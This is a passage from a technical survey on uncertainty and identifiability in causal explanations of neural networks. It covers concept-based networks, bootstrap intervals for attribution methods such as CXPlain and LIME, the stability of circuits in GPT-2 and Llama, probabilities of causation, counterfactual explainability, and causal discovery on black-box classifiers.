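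To evaluate the result, Rountree and colleagues exchange concept vectors between similar inputs and measure how much each one changes the output. The score is the share of this effect that comes from concepts labelled as present. On an aircraft control task, CCW-Net scored 94.5 percent and an earlier design, CW-Net, scored 50.0 percent. A score of 50 percent would be expected if the effect were spread evenly over all four concepts. CW-Net still identified the concepts with over 90 percent accuracy, so a network can identify the right concepts without using them to produce its output.

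Most of the improvement comes from the network's design rather than the new penalties. Without them, CCW-Net scored 88.1 percent on the aircraft task. In a car racing game, it scored 89.8 percent with the penalties and 87.5 percent without, a difference well within the margin of error. CW-Net scored only 33.1 percent in the game, but its driving was much closer to the commands it was supposed to copy, with a mean squared error of 0.0015 against 0.042 for CCW-Net. Rountree and colleagues report that both networks could complete the track. On bird photos, CCW-Net scored 91.3 percent without any of the penalties, compared with 41.6 percent for a standard concept-based network.

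CCW-Net needs no causal order among the concepts, because the experimenter sets their vectors inside the network rather than asking how one concept would affect another in the world. The score still depends on which concepts are included. When Rountree and colleagues removed one of the four aircraft concepts, the score fell from 97.3 percent in that set of tests to between 79.9 and 94.6 percent. A user who saw 94 percent could not tell that a relevant concept was missing. With 10 percent of the labels wrong, the score was even lower, at 71.6 percent, while the accuracy of the concepts hardly changed.

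## Error from sampling and estimation

Even with a correct causal model, two runs of the same explanation method can give a feature different scores. Most scores in the last three sections are estimates, and error can enter them in four places:

- An average effect depends on which inputs the researcher happened to sample.
- Many methods make random choices. LIME alters the input at random, and ReX cuts images at random, which is why it averages over many partitions.
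- Some methods train a second network to produce the explanations, and its training adds error.
- Training the explained network again would give it different weights, and perhaps different explanations.

Researchers express sampling and estimation error as an interval around the estimate. A method's 90 percent intervals are calibrated if they contain the true value 90 percent of the time. Uncalibrated intervals can still rank estimates by reliability if wider intervals tend to have larger errors, but they don't show how large the errors are.

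### A bootstrap interval from 100 inputs

Suppose an auditor changes one entry on each of 100 applicants' forms, and the lender's network changes its decision for 30 of them. Each of the 100 results is exact, but the estimate for all applicants, 0.30, is uncertain, because a different sample of 100 might have given 0.26 or 0.35.

The bootstrap estimates this uncertainty from the sample itself. A program draws 100 applicants at random from the original 100, returning each one before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the share of changed decisions in the new sample, then repeats the process thousands of times. The bootstrap interval covers the middle 95 percent of these shares, from about 0.21 to 0.39. If the auditor had tested 10,000 applicants and found 3,000 changed decisions, the interval would be about 0.291 to 0.309.

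The bootstrap measures only how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. If all 100 applicants came from one branch of the bank, we can learn little from the interval about the other branches. The bootstrap also doesn't measure error from a biased formula. In the earlier example of x₁x₂⁴, where the quadratic approximation wrongly gives 0, more data would only narrow the interval around 0. The credible intervals for concept effects likewise don't account for mistakes in the edited questions.

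### Repeated runs and retrained networks

*Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* (Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) compares the feature rankings from repeated runs of four methods on the same classifier. The scores below are 0 if every run gives the same ranking and 1 if the rankings have nothing in common. BayesLIME is a version of LIME that reports credible intervals, and the next subsection covers CXPlain.

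| Method | Diabetes data, 8 features | Synthetic data, 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| CXPlain | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| BayesLIME | 0.86 | 0.97 |

These figures don't establish which method is most stable. KernelSHAP's scores on the synthetic data had a standard deviation of about 10⁴⁵, which looks like a numerical failure. In another experiment on the same data, Madaan and colleagues report 0.07 for both KernelSHAP and LIME. Features with high scores were no more stable than the rest, so users can't assume that the highest-scoring features are the reliable ones. The correlation between a feature's score and its variability was 0.13 on the diabetes data and 0.01 on the synthetic data.

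Retraining a network can change its attribution scores much more than the explanation method's random choices do. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares KernelSHAP scores across networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Of 435 pairs of features, 380 swapped order more than 10 percent of the time. The control was 20 KernelSHAP runs on one fixed network with different background samples. Scores varied about eight times as much between networks as between these runs.

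Broader explanations may change less when a network is retrained. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studies networks that plan vehicle routes, each trained from four random starts. The highest-scoring location was the same in about half of the comparisons, while the most important group of features was the same in 63 to 99 percent, depending on the network's design.

Whether variation between retrained networks counts as error depends on the question. A rejected applicant wants to know about the network that rejected them, and its weights are known, so the explanation isn't wrong just because a retrained network would have relied on other features. The variation counts as error for a researcher who studies one network to learn what networks trained on such data generally rely on.

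### CXPlain

Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, designed a method that reports an interval with every score. They believed they were the first to use a bootstrap ensemble of explainers for this purpose. The method works as follows:

1. Run the network on each training input, once in full and once with each feature masked. Use the true label to calculate the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is. The raw score Δᵢ is the loss with feature i masked minus the loss with every feature present.
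2. Divide each raw score by their sum, ωᵢ = Δᵢ / Σⱼ Δⱼ, so that the scores for one input add up to 1.
3. Train a second network, the explainer, to predict these shares from the input alone.
4. Repeat step 3 with training sets drawn by the bootstrap. The median of the explainers' scores is the estimate, and their 5th and 95th percentiles form a 90 percent interval.

For example, suppose a network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9. The usual loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. Suppose also that masking income lowers the probability to 0.6, which raises the loss by 0.41, and masking expenses lowers the probability to 0.8, which raises the loss by 0.12. If no other feature matters, income gets a share of 0.77 and expenses 0.23.

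The explainer is needed because the first step uses the true label, which nobody has yet for a new loan applicant. It is also fast, since it scores all features in one run.

If masking a feature improves the prediction, its raw score is negative and the shares no longer lie between 0 and 1. The scores also fail when either of two features is enough for the prediction, as in the forest fire example, because both features then get a score of zero.

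#### Interval width and error

Schwab and Karlen tested the intervals on 100 held-out images of handwritten digits. They masked parts of each image, ranked the parts by how much masking them changed the network's confidence, and compared this ranking with the explainers'. They calculated the correlation between the parts' rank errors and the widths of their intervals.

With five explainers, the correlation between width and error was significantly higher than for randomly chosen widths (p < 0.001), and it was higher still with 100. Schwab and Karlen call the correlation strong but show its size only in a graph. The p-value is evidence that the widths carry some information about error, but it doesn't measure how much.

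This experiment tests whether the intervals rank estimates by reliability, not whether the 90 percent intervals contain the true score 90 percent of the time. There is reason to doubt that they do, because all the explainers in an ensemble have the same design and may all give nearly the same wrong score. For this test, Schwab and Karlen used a simple design, which was significantly less accurate in another experiment than one built for images.

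#### A narrower notion of cause

CXPlain uses the economist Clive Granger's definition of cause. X causes Y if we can predict Y better with all the available information than with all of it except X. The definition assumes that the data include every relevant variable and that causes come before their effects. These assumptions are often doubtful in economics, but they hold for a deterministic network, whose output depends only on its inputs.

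This notion is still narrower than causation in an SCM, because it counts only effects that make the prediction more accurate. Suppose the other answer had been correct in the example above. Masking income would still lower the same probability from 0.9 to 0.6, but the loss would now fall from 2.30 to 0.92, so income's raw score would be −1.39. The score changes even though the network responds to masking in the same way, because the score depends on what happened to the applicant later.

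With an SCM, a researcher can also set income to any value, hold other variables fixed as a contingency, or let expenses change along with income. CXPlain only compares a feature's presence with its absence. Schwab and Karlen warn that its scores do not indicate causes in the real world.

### Intervals without access to the network

Sometimes a researcher has only a fixed list of inputs and outputs and can't run the network again. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access*, Ahn, Grana and colleagues (2023) fit a polynomial to the network's outputs on the recorded inputs closest to the case being explained. Its slope with respect to each feature estimates how strongly the output responds to that feature. To get an interval, they refit the polynomial to many random subsets of these inputs and take percentiles of the slopes.

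They tested this on a mathematical function with known slopes across many settings, recording how wide the intervals were and how often they contained the true slopes. Up to about 80 percent coverage, the bootstrap did no better than the standard regression formula. Beyond that, the formula's intervals grew much wider with little gain in coverage, while the bootstrap intervals continued to improve. An adapted version of BayesLIME also exceeded 80 percent only when its intervals were impractically wide.

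Ahn and colleagues do not guarantee any level of coverage. They call the results "uncertainty intervals" instead of confidence intervals because the polynomial rarely has the same shape as the network's function. A user can choose settings that give a desired width, but cannot determine the coverage without knowing the true slopes.

Including more distant neighbours makes the polynomial fit worse, but it also makes the slopes more similar across subsets, so the interval narrows when it should widen. Large subsets also narrow the interval. For a simple average, subsets that contain 90 percent of the points, drawn without repeats, give an interval only a third as wide as the ordinary bootstrap's. Ahn and colleagues used 90 percent for two of their three real datasets, including the one with a neural network.

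*Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) presents EAGLE, a method that chooses which altered inputs to run through the model so that it learns as much as possible. On two financial datasets, its 90 percent credible intervals were narrower than those of BayesLIME and a similar method. The narrower intervals are an improvement only if they contain the true values as often as the wider ones do.

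### Explanations from uncertain weights

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, treat the network's weights as uncertain. They draw several plausible sets of weights and compute an explanation for each, which gives a distribution of explanations. They do this in three ways:

- A deep ensemble consists of networks trained from different random starts. They used five.
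- Monte Carlo dropout switches off neurons at random each time the network runs.
- The Laplace approximation draws weights from a bell curve around the trained ones.

They also show how to separate variation between networks from variation between repeated runs of LIME. Suppose two networks are equally plausible, and LIME's score for a feature averages 0.6 on one and 0.2 on the other, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs on either network. Each average is 0.2 from their mean of 0.4, so the variance between networks is 0.2² = 0.04. The variance between runs is 0.1² = 0.01, which makes the total 0.05. Using more samples in LIME could remove only the 0.01. Measuring the two parts separately requires several runs per network, but Chen and colleagues ran LIME once on each, which gives only the total.

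Their theory bounds the error in an average score that comes from using only S sets of weights. If scores lie between 0 and 1, this error is at most √(ln 40 / (2S)) with 95 percent confidence. The bound is 0.30 for the 20 sets they drew with dropout and Laplace, and 0.61 for the ensemble of five. These are worst cases, and the typical error will be smaller. Drawing the weights from the wrong distribution adds another error, which more draws do not reduce.

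#### Testing the bands

Chen and colleagues studied networks that classify faults in electrical signals. They scored each moment of a signal by covering part of the signal and measuring the change in the network's confidence. They then built bands from some draws of these scores and checked how often the bands contained the scores from other draws. With dropout, the 90 percent bands contained 82.1 percent of new scores. This shortfall is expected when percentiles are estimated from 20 draws, but a user who takes "90 percent" literally would be too confident.

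For the ensemble, they used the range of four networks' scores as the band for the fifth. If the five networks are interchangeable, the fifth score is equally likely to have any of the five ranks, and three of those lie inside the range. The expected coverage is therefore 60 percent, and they found 60.1 percent.

These results show that the bands predict further draws from the same procedure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show that the bands would contain the scores from the correct distribution of weights, which nobody knows.

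The average explanation could also be checked against the true location of each fault, which was known because the signals were generated. For the seven types of fault where this comparison was informative, the overlap between the fault and the highest-scoring moments was 0.26 for a single network and 0.30 for the ensemble. Dropout and Laplace brought no clear gain. The overlap is weak evidence about the explanations, since a network may rely on a part of the signal that contains no fault.

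### How stable are circuits?

The same kinds of error affect causal claims about a network's internal parts. A circuit is a small set of internal connections that seems to produce a particular behaviour. To find one, a program scores every connection on many prompts, averages the scores and keeps the connections with the largest averages.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B on three simple tasks: making a verb agree with its subject, identifying who receives something in a short story, and completing a range of years with a later year.

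The exact effect of a connection on one prompt is the change in the output when the connection's value is replaced with its value from an altered prompt, such as one with "books" instead of "book". This replacement is called an interchange intervention. An exact score takes two runs for each connection and prompt, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores only for GPT-2 small and two of the tasks.

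They found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half of its mean. Each effect is exact, so this variation reflects how much more the connection matters for some prompts than for others, rather than error. Edge attribution patching, a common shortcut, uses gradients to estimate the effects of all connections at once. Its scores varied more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean.

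Méloux and colleagues conclude that it is hard to identify stable circuits from a limited sample. The connections' averages are more stable than this suggests. Over 100 prompts, the standard error of an average is 5 percent of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10 percent if the two are equal. But if many connections have nearly equal averages, these small errors determine which ones the program selects for the circuit.

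#### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples of prompts and searched for a circuit in each, using a refined version of the shortcut called EAP-IG. They compared every two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 20 connections that share 10 have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. These are the average overlaps:

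| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Recipient in a story | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Later year | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |

They tentatively suggest an overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one of these eight results reaches it.

When they generated new prompts instead of resampling the old ones, the average overlap rose from 0.56 to 0.79. They take this as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust even if individual connections fluctuate. The gap is puzzlingly large, though, because bootstrap samples should vary about as much as new samples of the same size. The circuits also differed in quality. For the story task on Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit's answer differed from the full model's on 66 percent of prompts in the bootstrap test and 15 percent in the test with new prompts. Something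 besides sampling, such as the number of prompts, may have differed between the tests.

Rewording the prompts gave an average overlap of 0.80, but this test did not include verb agreement. On the five combinations of model and task included in all three tests, the average overlap was 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new prompts and 0.80 for rewording.

The choice of method had an even larger effect. On the task with years, one variant of EAP-IG found a circuit of 10 connections in the instruction-trained Llama, and another found one of 28. The two circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086, although they disagreed with the full model about equally often. More prompts would not necessarily make the circuits more similar, because the variants measure different things.

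#### Better scores and different phrasings

Part of the instability comes from the scoring formula. EAP-IG changes the altered prompt into the original in small steps, averages the gradient over those steps, and multiplies the average by the total change in the connection's value. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) instead multiplies each step's gradient by the change in value during that step.

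Suppose a connection's value rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the steps and then stays there, while the gradient is 2 in the first half and 10 in the second. The connection contributes 2 × 1 = 2, because its value does not change while the gradient is 10. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives a score of 6. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and found that their method's circuits overlapped across sets at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

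They also found variation that better estimates can't remove. GPT-2 small uses different connections for different sentence patterns in the same task. For verb agreement, the patterns fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common. This can be consistent with the overlap of 0.80 after rewording, because an average over a similar mix of phrasings can be stable even if each phrasing has its own circuit. But such an average may not describe how the model handles any particular sentence.

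#### Guaranteed stability

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) keep only the parts of a circuit that recur when the examples are resampled. They delete examples at random, search for a circuit in the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. In their main image experiments, they deleted each example with probability 0.6 and kept a neuron only if they could be confident that it would appear in more than 95 percent of such searches.

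They prove that, with 99.9 percent confidence, the resulting circuit would not change after a limited number of edits to the dataset. The maximum number of edits is log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down, where p is the deletion probability and τ is the required share. For their image settings the maximum is 1, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing a single image. Other settings and larger datasets allow up to 59 edits.

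This guarantee covers only stability, so a search that always selects the same wrong neurons would also satisfy it. As further evidence, Anani and colleagues report that their circuits correctly identified 94 percent of a set of unusually difficult photographs, compared with 7 percent for the full network. However, they tested the circuit for each class only on images of that class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100 percent on crocodiles. The circuits also correctly classify many photographs that the network gets wrong, whereas a faithful description of the network should reproduce its mistakes.

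## What data cannot settle about a causal explanation

Testing more inputs reduces sampling error, but some causal questions stay open however much data there is, because two SCMs can fit all the data equally well and still imply different answers.

### Two coins

Let X and U be independent fair coins that show 0 or 1. Nobody observes U, which is a background factor. Consider two models of a third variable, Y:

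- Model A: Y = U
- Model B: Y = X ⊕ U, so Y is 1 when exactly one coin shows 1

In both models, each of the four combinations of X and Y occurs a quarter of the time. Experiments on X can't distinguish the models either, because in both models Y equals 1 in half of the cases whether we set X to 0 or to 1.

Suppose we observe X = 1 and Y = 1, and ask what Y would have been if X had been 0. In model A, U must be 1, so Y would still have been 1. In model B, U must be 0, so Y would have been 0.

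Every case has two values of Y, one for each setting of X. The table shows how common each pair of values is.

| Y if X = 0 | Y if X = 1 | Share in model A | Share in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

An experiment measures how often Y is 1 under each setting of X, but it can't show which values Y would take in the same case under both settings, because each case gets only one. If 30 percent of cases followed model B and the rest followed model A, the data would again look the same, and the probability that Y would have been 0 without X = 1 would be 30 percent. The data are consistent with any value of this probability from 0 to 1.

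This is an instance of the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, under which models that agree at one level of Pearl's hierarchy generally need not agree at a higher one (Chen and Du, 2025, *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*).

### When the ambiguity affects a network

The ambiguity disappears when X is an input to a network and Y is its output, because we can run the network with both values of X. Gao and Zhao (2024) note in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance* that the ambiguity also does not arise when the outcome is a deterministic function of independent explanatory variables.

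The ambiguity also arises when the question is about a cause of the inputs. In *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), Plečko and Bareinboim discuss admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where a 1975 analysis found that men were 14 percent more likely to get in than women. Gender might affect the decision directly, or through the department a student applies to.

Suppose a network made these decisions from two entries, gender and department. We could change a woman's gender entry and run the network again to see whether its decision changes. But we might also ask what the network would have decided if she had been a man from the start, in which case she might have applied to a different department. If half of the women and half of the men apply to science departments, gender may have no effect on anyone's choice, as in model A, or it may reverse everyone's choice, as in model B.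 The network gives an exact output for any form we submit, but the data fit both models and so don't determine which department to put on the form.

### Bounds on the probability of necessity

One response is to report every answer that the data allow. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, do this for the probability of necessity (PN). This is the probability that Y would have been 0 if X had been 0, given that both were in fact 1. It turns the but-for test into a probability. When both experimental and observational data are available, the bounds are:

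PN ≥ [P(Y = 1) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0))] / P(X = 1, Y = 1)

PN ≤ [P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)) − P(X = 0, Y = 0)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1)

A lower bound below 0 counts as 0, and an upper bound above 1 counts as 1. For the two coins, the bounds are (1/2 − 1/2) / (1/4) = 0 and (1/2 − 1/4) / (1/4) = 1, so any probability from 0 to 1 remains possible. Narrowing these bounds requires further assumptions.

In other cases the bounds are surprisingly informative. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a patient who died after choosing to take a drug. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who were not given it. This suggests that the drug was responsible for only 2 in 16 deaths, or 12.5 percent, among those who took it. In records of patients who made their own choice, half took the drug, and 2 of every 1,000 users died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users.

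The overall death rate in these records is 0.015, and users who died make up 0.001 of all patients. The lower bound is therefore (0.015 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 1, so the drug certainly caused the death. Non-users who died make up 14 of every 1,000 patients in the records. That is already the number who would die if nobody took the drug, so none of the users who died would have died without it.

A small change in the data would remove this certainty. If the death rate without the drug were 14.5 per 1,000 instead of 14, the lower bound would fall from 1 to 0.5. The argument also requires both studies to describe the same population.

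#### The cost of a single answer

An extra assumption can reduce the range to one number. Monotonicity, which epidemiologists call "no prevention", means that X = 1 does not prevent Y = 1 in any individual. PN then equals the lower bound. For the two coins, PN is 0, because monotonicity rules out model B, where X = 1 prevents Y = 1 in half the cases.

In the loan model from the first section, 18 percent of applicants have negative cashflow, 13 percent have both high expenses and negative cashflow, and 10 percent would have negative cashflow if everyone had low expenses. A bank that knows these figures but not the model's equations can conclude only that, for an applicant with high expenses and negative cashflow, the probability that the high expenses were necessary for the negative cashflow is between 62 percent, which is (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.13, and 100 percent.

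The equations give 69 percent, which lies inside the range. Assuming monotonicity gives exactly 62 percent, which is wrong because high expenses prevent negative cashflow for 5 percent of applicants in this model, the low earners whose background factor reverses the usual result. The bank could not discover from its data that such applicants exist.

Courts have often treated a doubled risk as a sign that an exposure more likely than not caused a harm. Tian and Pearl show that this rule is cautious if there is no confounding, meaning that exposed people would have had the same risk as unexposed people if they had not been exposed. PN is then at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it, so PN is above one half whenever the risk more than doubles. PN can also be above one half when the risk increases by less. In model B, the risk does not change at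 all and PN is 1.

Partial knowledge of the causal diagram can narrow the range by excluding some of the models that fit the data, as *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes. For variables with more than two values, *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives explicit formulas for the bounds.

### Counterfactual explainability

Gao and Zhao study how much of the variation in an outcome a factor accounts for. Their starting point is the heritability of a trait such as height. Imagine a twin who grows up in exactly the same environment as you but gets a fresh random draw of genes. If Y is your height and Y′ is your twin's, the counterfactual explainability of genes is

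ξ = Var(Y − Y′) / (2 Var(Y)).

It is 0 if the twins always have the same height, and 1 if their heights are uncorrelated. In a general SCM with independent background factors, we redraw the factor for one chosen variable, keep the rest, and compute Y′ from the equations.

For the two coins, the explainability of X is 0 in model A, because X has no effect. In model B, redrawing X changes its value half of the time, and Y changes whenever X does, so the difference in Y has variance 1/2. Y itself has variance 1/4, which gives ξ = (1/2) / (2 × 1/4) = 1.

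#### Assuming that ranks stay the same

Gao and Zhao get a single answer by assuming comonotonicity, which means that changing a variable's causes never reverses the order of individuals on that variable. For example, someone whose income is at the 80th percentile among similar people who stopped at high school would also be at the 80th percentile among graduates if they had gone to university. Under this assumption, a program can estimate the percentiles from data and use them to fill in the missing value in each pair.

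The two coins satisfy comonotonicity only in model A. In model B, cases with the higher Y when X is 0 have the lower Y when X is 1. An analyst who assumes comonotonicity therefore reports an explainability of 0 even if model B is true.

Gao and Zhao say that the assumption's convenience does not justify it in practice. The result is still somewhat useful when the assumption fails, because it is often the lowest explainability that the data allow for a factor or set of factors. It is the lowest if no causal chain leads from one factor in the set to another through a variable outside the set. There is no general formula for the highest explainability they allow.

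They applied the method to the incomes of American adults in 1994 and 2018, assuming that sex and race may affect education and that all three may affect income. In most age groups, the three factors together explained 10 to 15 percent of the variation in the logarithm of income. Education alone explained 5.4 to 15.7 percent, sex 1.3 to 9.3 percent, and race little or nothing. Two other ways of estimating the distributions gave considerably different results, so these percentages depend on the statistical method as well as on comonotonicity.

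#### The same function with different arrows

Explainability also depends on the causal graph, even when we know the function completely. One example is a network that computes the product W₁W₂ from earlier, where each input is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Below, E₁ and E₂ are independent random signs.

| How the inputs arise | Explainability of W₁ | Explainability of W₂ |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ = E₁, W₂ = E₂ | 1 | 1 |
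| W₁ = E₁, W₂ = W₁E₂ | 0 | 1 |
| W₂ = E₂, W₁ = W₂E₁ | 1 | 0 |

Flipping either input given to the network reverses its output, but in the middle row, flipping W₁ in the world also flips W₂, so the product stays the same. In all three rows, the two inputs look like independent coin flips and an experiment on either one would give the same frequencies, so even someone who knows the network perfectly can't tell which row applies.

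#### Confidence intervals for explainability

In *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability* (2026, first released in December 2025), Zhang and Gao developed confidence intervals for explainability when researchers have only a fixed dataset. They assume that the factors are independent, which many survey experiments ensure by randomising each one separately. They also assume that each individual's outcome is Y = f(W) + E, where W stands for all the factors and the individual's error E stays the same whatever values the factors take.

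These assumptions make explainability identifiable as the share of the outcome's variance that the best prediction from all the factors captures but the best prediction without the chosen factor does not. Zhang and Gao estimate this share and then correct the estimate for bias. In large samples, the result is at least as precise when the method uses the factors' independence as when it does not.

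Zhang and Gao first test whether explainability is exactly zero, because the usual interval fails in that case. Zero explainability means that changing the factor would not change anyone's outcome. If so, randomly reassigning the factor's values should make no systematic difference to the results. The test repeats this reassignment many times and counts how often the association is at least as strong as in the real data. If that happens in 9 of 999 reassignments, the p-value is (1 + 9) / (1 + 999) = 0.01. They applied the method to a survey experiment on attitudes to admitting immigrants and found several factors with non-zero explainability.

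This test can't detect the effect of X in model B. Changing X would change every outcome, but the data are exactly what we would expect if X had no effect, so a larger sample does not help. The assumption of a constant individual error rules out such a case in advance.

### Models in which every counterfactual has one answer

Chen and Du look for classes of SCMs in which the data determine the answers to all counterfactual questions. They show that finding these answers does not require recovering the true background factors. Suppose one model has Y = X + U and another has Y = X + 2V, where V is always half of U. The background factors have different values, but both models give the same answer to every counterfactual question. Chen and Du call a suitable one-to-one match between two models' background factors an exogenous isomorphism, and prove that models matched in this way agree on all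 counterfactuals.

One of the classes they study is bijective SCMs, in which we can work out a variable's background factor exactly from its value and its causes. This is not enough to settle a counterfactual, because we also need to know how an outcome under one setting of the causes corresponds to an outcome under another. The two coin models are both bijective but differ in this correspondence.

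Triangular monotonic SCMs supply this link. In these models, each variable depends only on its own background factor and on variables earlier in a causal order, and raising the background factor either always raises the variable or always lowers it. If the background factors are also independent and the causal order is known, observational data determine every counterfactual. Model B is not monotonic, because raising U raises Y when X is 0 but lowers it when X is 1.

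The loan model is not in this class either, because its background factors flip the usual result. A change in the cashflow factor worsens some applicants' cashflow and improves others'. A triangular monotonic model fitted to the bank's data could match every observed frequency and still give wrong answers about individual applicants.

### Learning the causal graph of a black box

The methods above start from a causal order, a causal graph or randomised factors. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2025) instead try to learn which features of an image affect a network's prediction, using only a set of labelled images and the network's outputs. The labels describe things people can recognise, such as "curved beak".

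Pixels determine the prediction completely, but labels never describe everything in the pixels. The network may respond to something without a label that tends to appear alongside a labelled feature. Sani and colleagues therefore use FCI, an established algorithm that allows for hidden common causes. It starts by connecting every pair of variables, then deletes a connection whenever two variables are independent given some of the others. It uses the pattern of these independences to work out the direction of the remaining connections, and the researchers add the rule that the prediction can't affect the image. There are four possible results for each feature:

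| Connection | Meaning |
|---|---|
| feature → prediction | The feature is a cause of the prediction |
| feature ↔ prediction | They share a hidden common cause, and the feature is not a cause |
| feature ∘→ prediction | The feature is a cause, they share a hidden common cause, or both |
| none | They are independent given some of the other features |

#### A simulation with a missing shape

Sani and colleagues tested this on 5,000 generated images containing bars, circles and rectangles. The correct answer depended only on vertical bars and circles, but horizontal bars and circles made rectangles more likely. They trained a network that predicted the answer with 81 percent accuracy, then left circles off the list of labels.

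FCI found that vertical bars were a possible cause of the prediction, and that rectangles were linked to it only by a hidden common cause. The evidence is that once we know whether there is a vertical bar, the presence of a horizontal bar gives no further information about the prediction, unless we also know that there is a rectangle. A rectangle without a horizontal bar is more likely to have come with a circle, and circles affect the prediction. This pattern would not occur if rectangles were a cause of the prediction and no feature were missing, so it alerts the analyst to a missing feature.

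#### Birds and X-rays

Sani and colleagues described the first real test in a 2020 version of the paper, using a network that sorted photos of birds into nine groups with 87 percent accuracy. They ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data, with 26 labelled attributes. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape were the possible causes of the network's output that appeared most consistently across the resampled versions.

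In the second test, a network classified chest X-rays, 120 with pneumonia and 119 without, and was 75 percent accurate on held-out images. The most stable possible causes were fluid around the lung, partial lung collapse and a finding called infiltration. Sani and colleagues found this reassuring because all three are clinically relevant to pneumonia.

The X-ray result is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers chose the comparison images from reports with "no findings", and the labels came from findings in the same reports. None of the comparison images therefore had any of the seven labelled conditions, so the presence of any one of them was a perfect sign of pneumonia in this dataset. A network that detected pneumonia in some other way would also have produced outputs associated with these labels.

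FCI also assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only when the graph requires it, never because effects cancel out. Model B violates this assumption because X and Y are independent even though X affects Y in every case. FCI would therefore delete the connection between them, making X appear irrelevant.

Sani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true graph for the birds or X-rays, and suggest checking the results by editing images. Researchers made a similar check on a commercial skin cancer classifier by comparing photos of the same lesions with and without violet skin markings, and found that the markings strongly affected its output. Researchers who can make such a comparison do not need to infer the effect from associations.

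### FADO and the average of several answers

*FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) addresses the separate question of what affects an outcome in the world. Its model, released in November 2026, takes a table of observations and predicts, for each feature, how much the average outcome would change if someone raised that feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. It expresses the change in standard deviations of the outcome.

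FADO is a neural network trained on simulated data. At each training step, a program generated random SCMs, produced a table of data from each, and computed the true effects from the SCMs' equations. FADO learned to predict these effects from the tables alone. The SCMs came from 11 families, including linear models, models with curved relationships, and models with hidden confounders (unobserved common causes).

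On new SCMs from these families, FADO's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects for linear models and 0.74 for linear models with hidden confounders. A baseline that used only each feature's correlation with the outcome scored 0.62 and 0.60. In a separate comparison on linear data, FADO scored 0.98 with non-Gaussian noise, where the effects are identifiable in theory, and 0.79 with Gaussian noise, where they generally are not.

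#### What FADO aims for when models fit equally well

Flaxman and colleagues prove that the ideal output under FADO's training objective is a weighted average of the effects in all the SCMs that could have produced the table. Each SCM's weight depends on how well it fits the table and how common it was in training. When several SCMs fit equally well, their relative weights depend only on how common each was in training.

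Suppose X and Y follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.6. If X causes Y, the effect of X is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. If Y causes X, the effect is 0. Both models produce the same data. If the two models were equally common in training, the ideal output is 0.6, which is wrong in both cases. If models where X causes Y were three times as common, the ideal output would be 0.9 for the same data.

The two models give effects of 0 and 1.2, so an answer of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.36 whichever model is true. Flaxman and colleagues prove that no method based on observational data can guarantee a lower expected squared error under both models. An experiment on X would resolve this ambiguity, unlike the one in the two-coin example. Without an experiment, a user would learn more from seeing both effects than from seeing their average.

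#### A narrow interval around the wrong answer

Flaxman and colleagues ran FADO on 100 bootstrap resamples of each data table and used the spread of its outputs to measure uncertainty. The next table shows how well this worked on simulated data.

| Data | 95 percent intervals containing the true effect | Correlation between spread and error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, effects identifiable | 82 percent | 0.88 |
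| Linear, effects not identifiable | 39 percent | 0.89 |
| Hidden confounders | 72 percent | 0.89 |

The spread ranks the estimates well by reliability, but the intervals are not calibrated and perform worst in models where the effects are not identifiable. In those models, only 25 percent of the intervals for features that affected the outcome contained the true effect.

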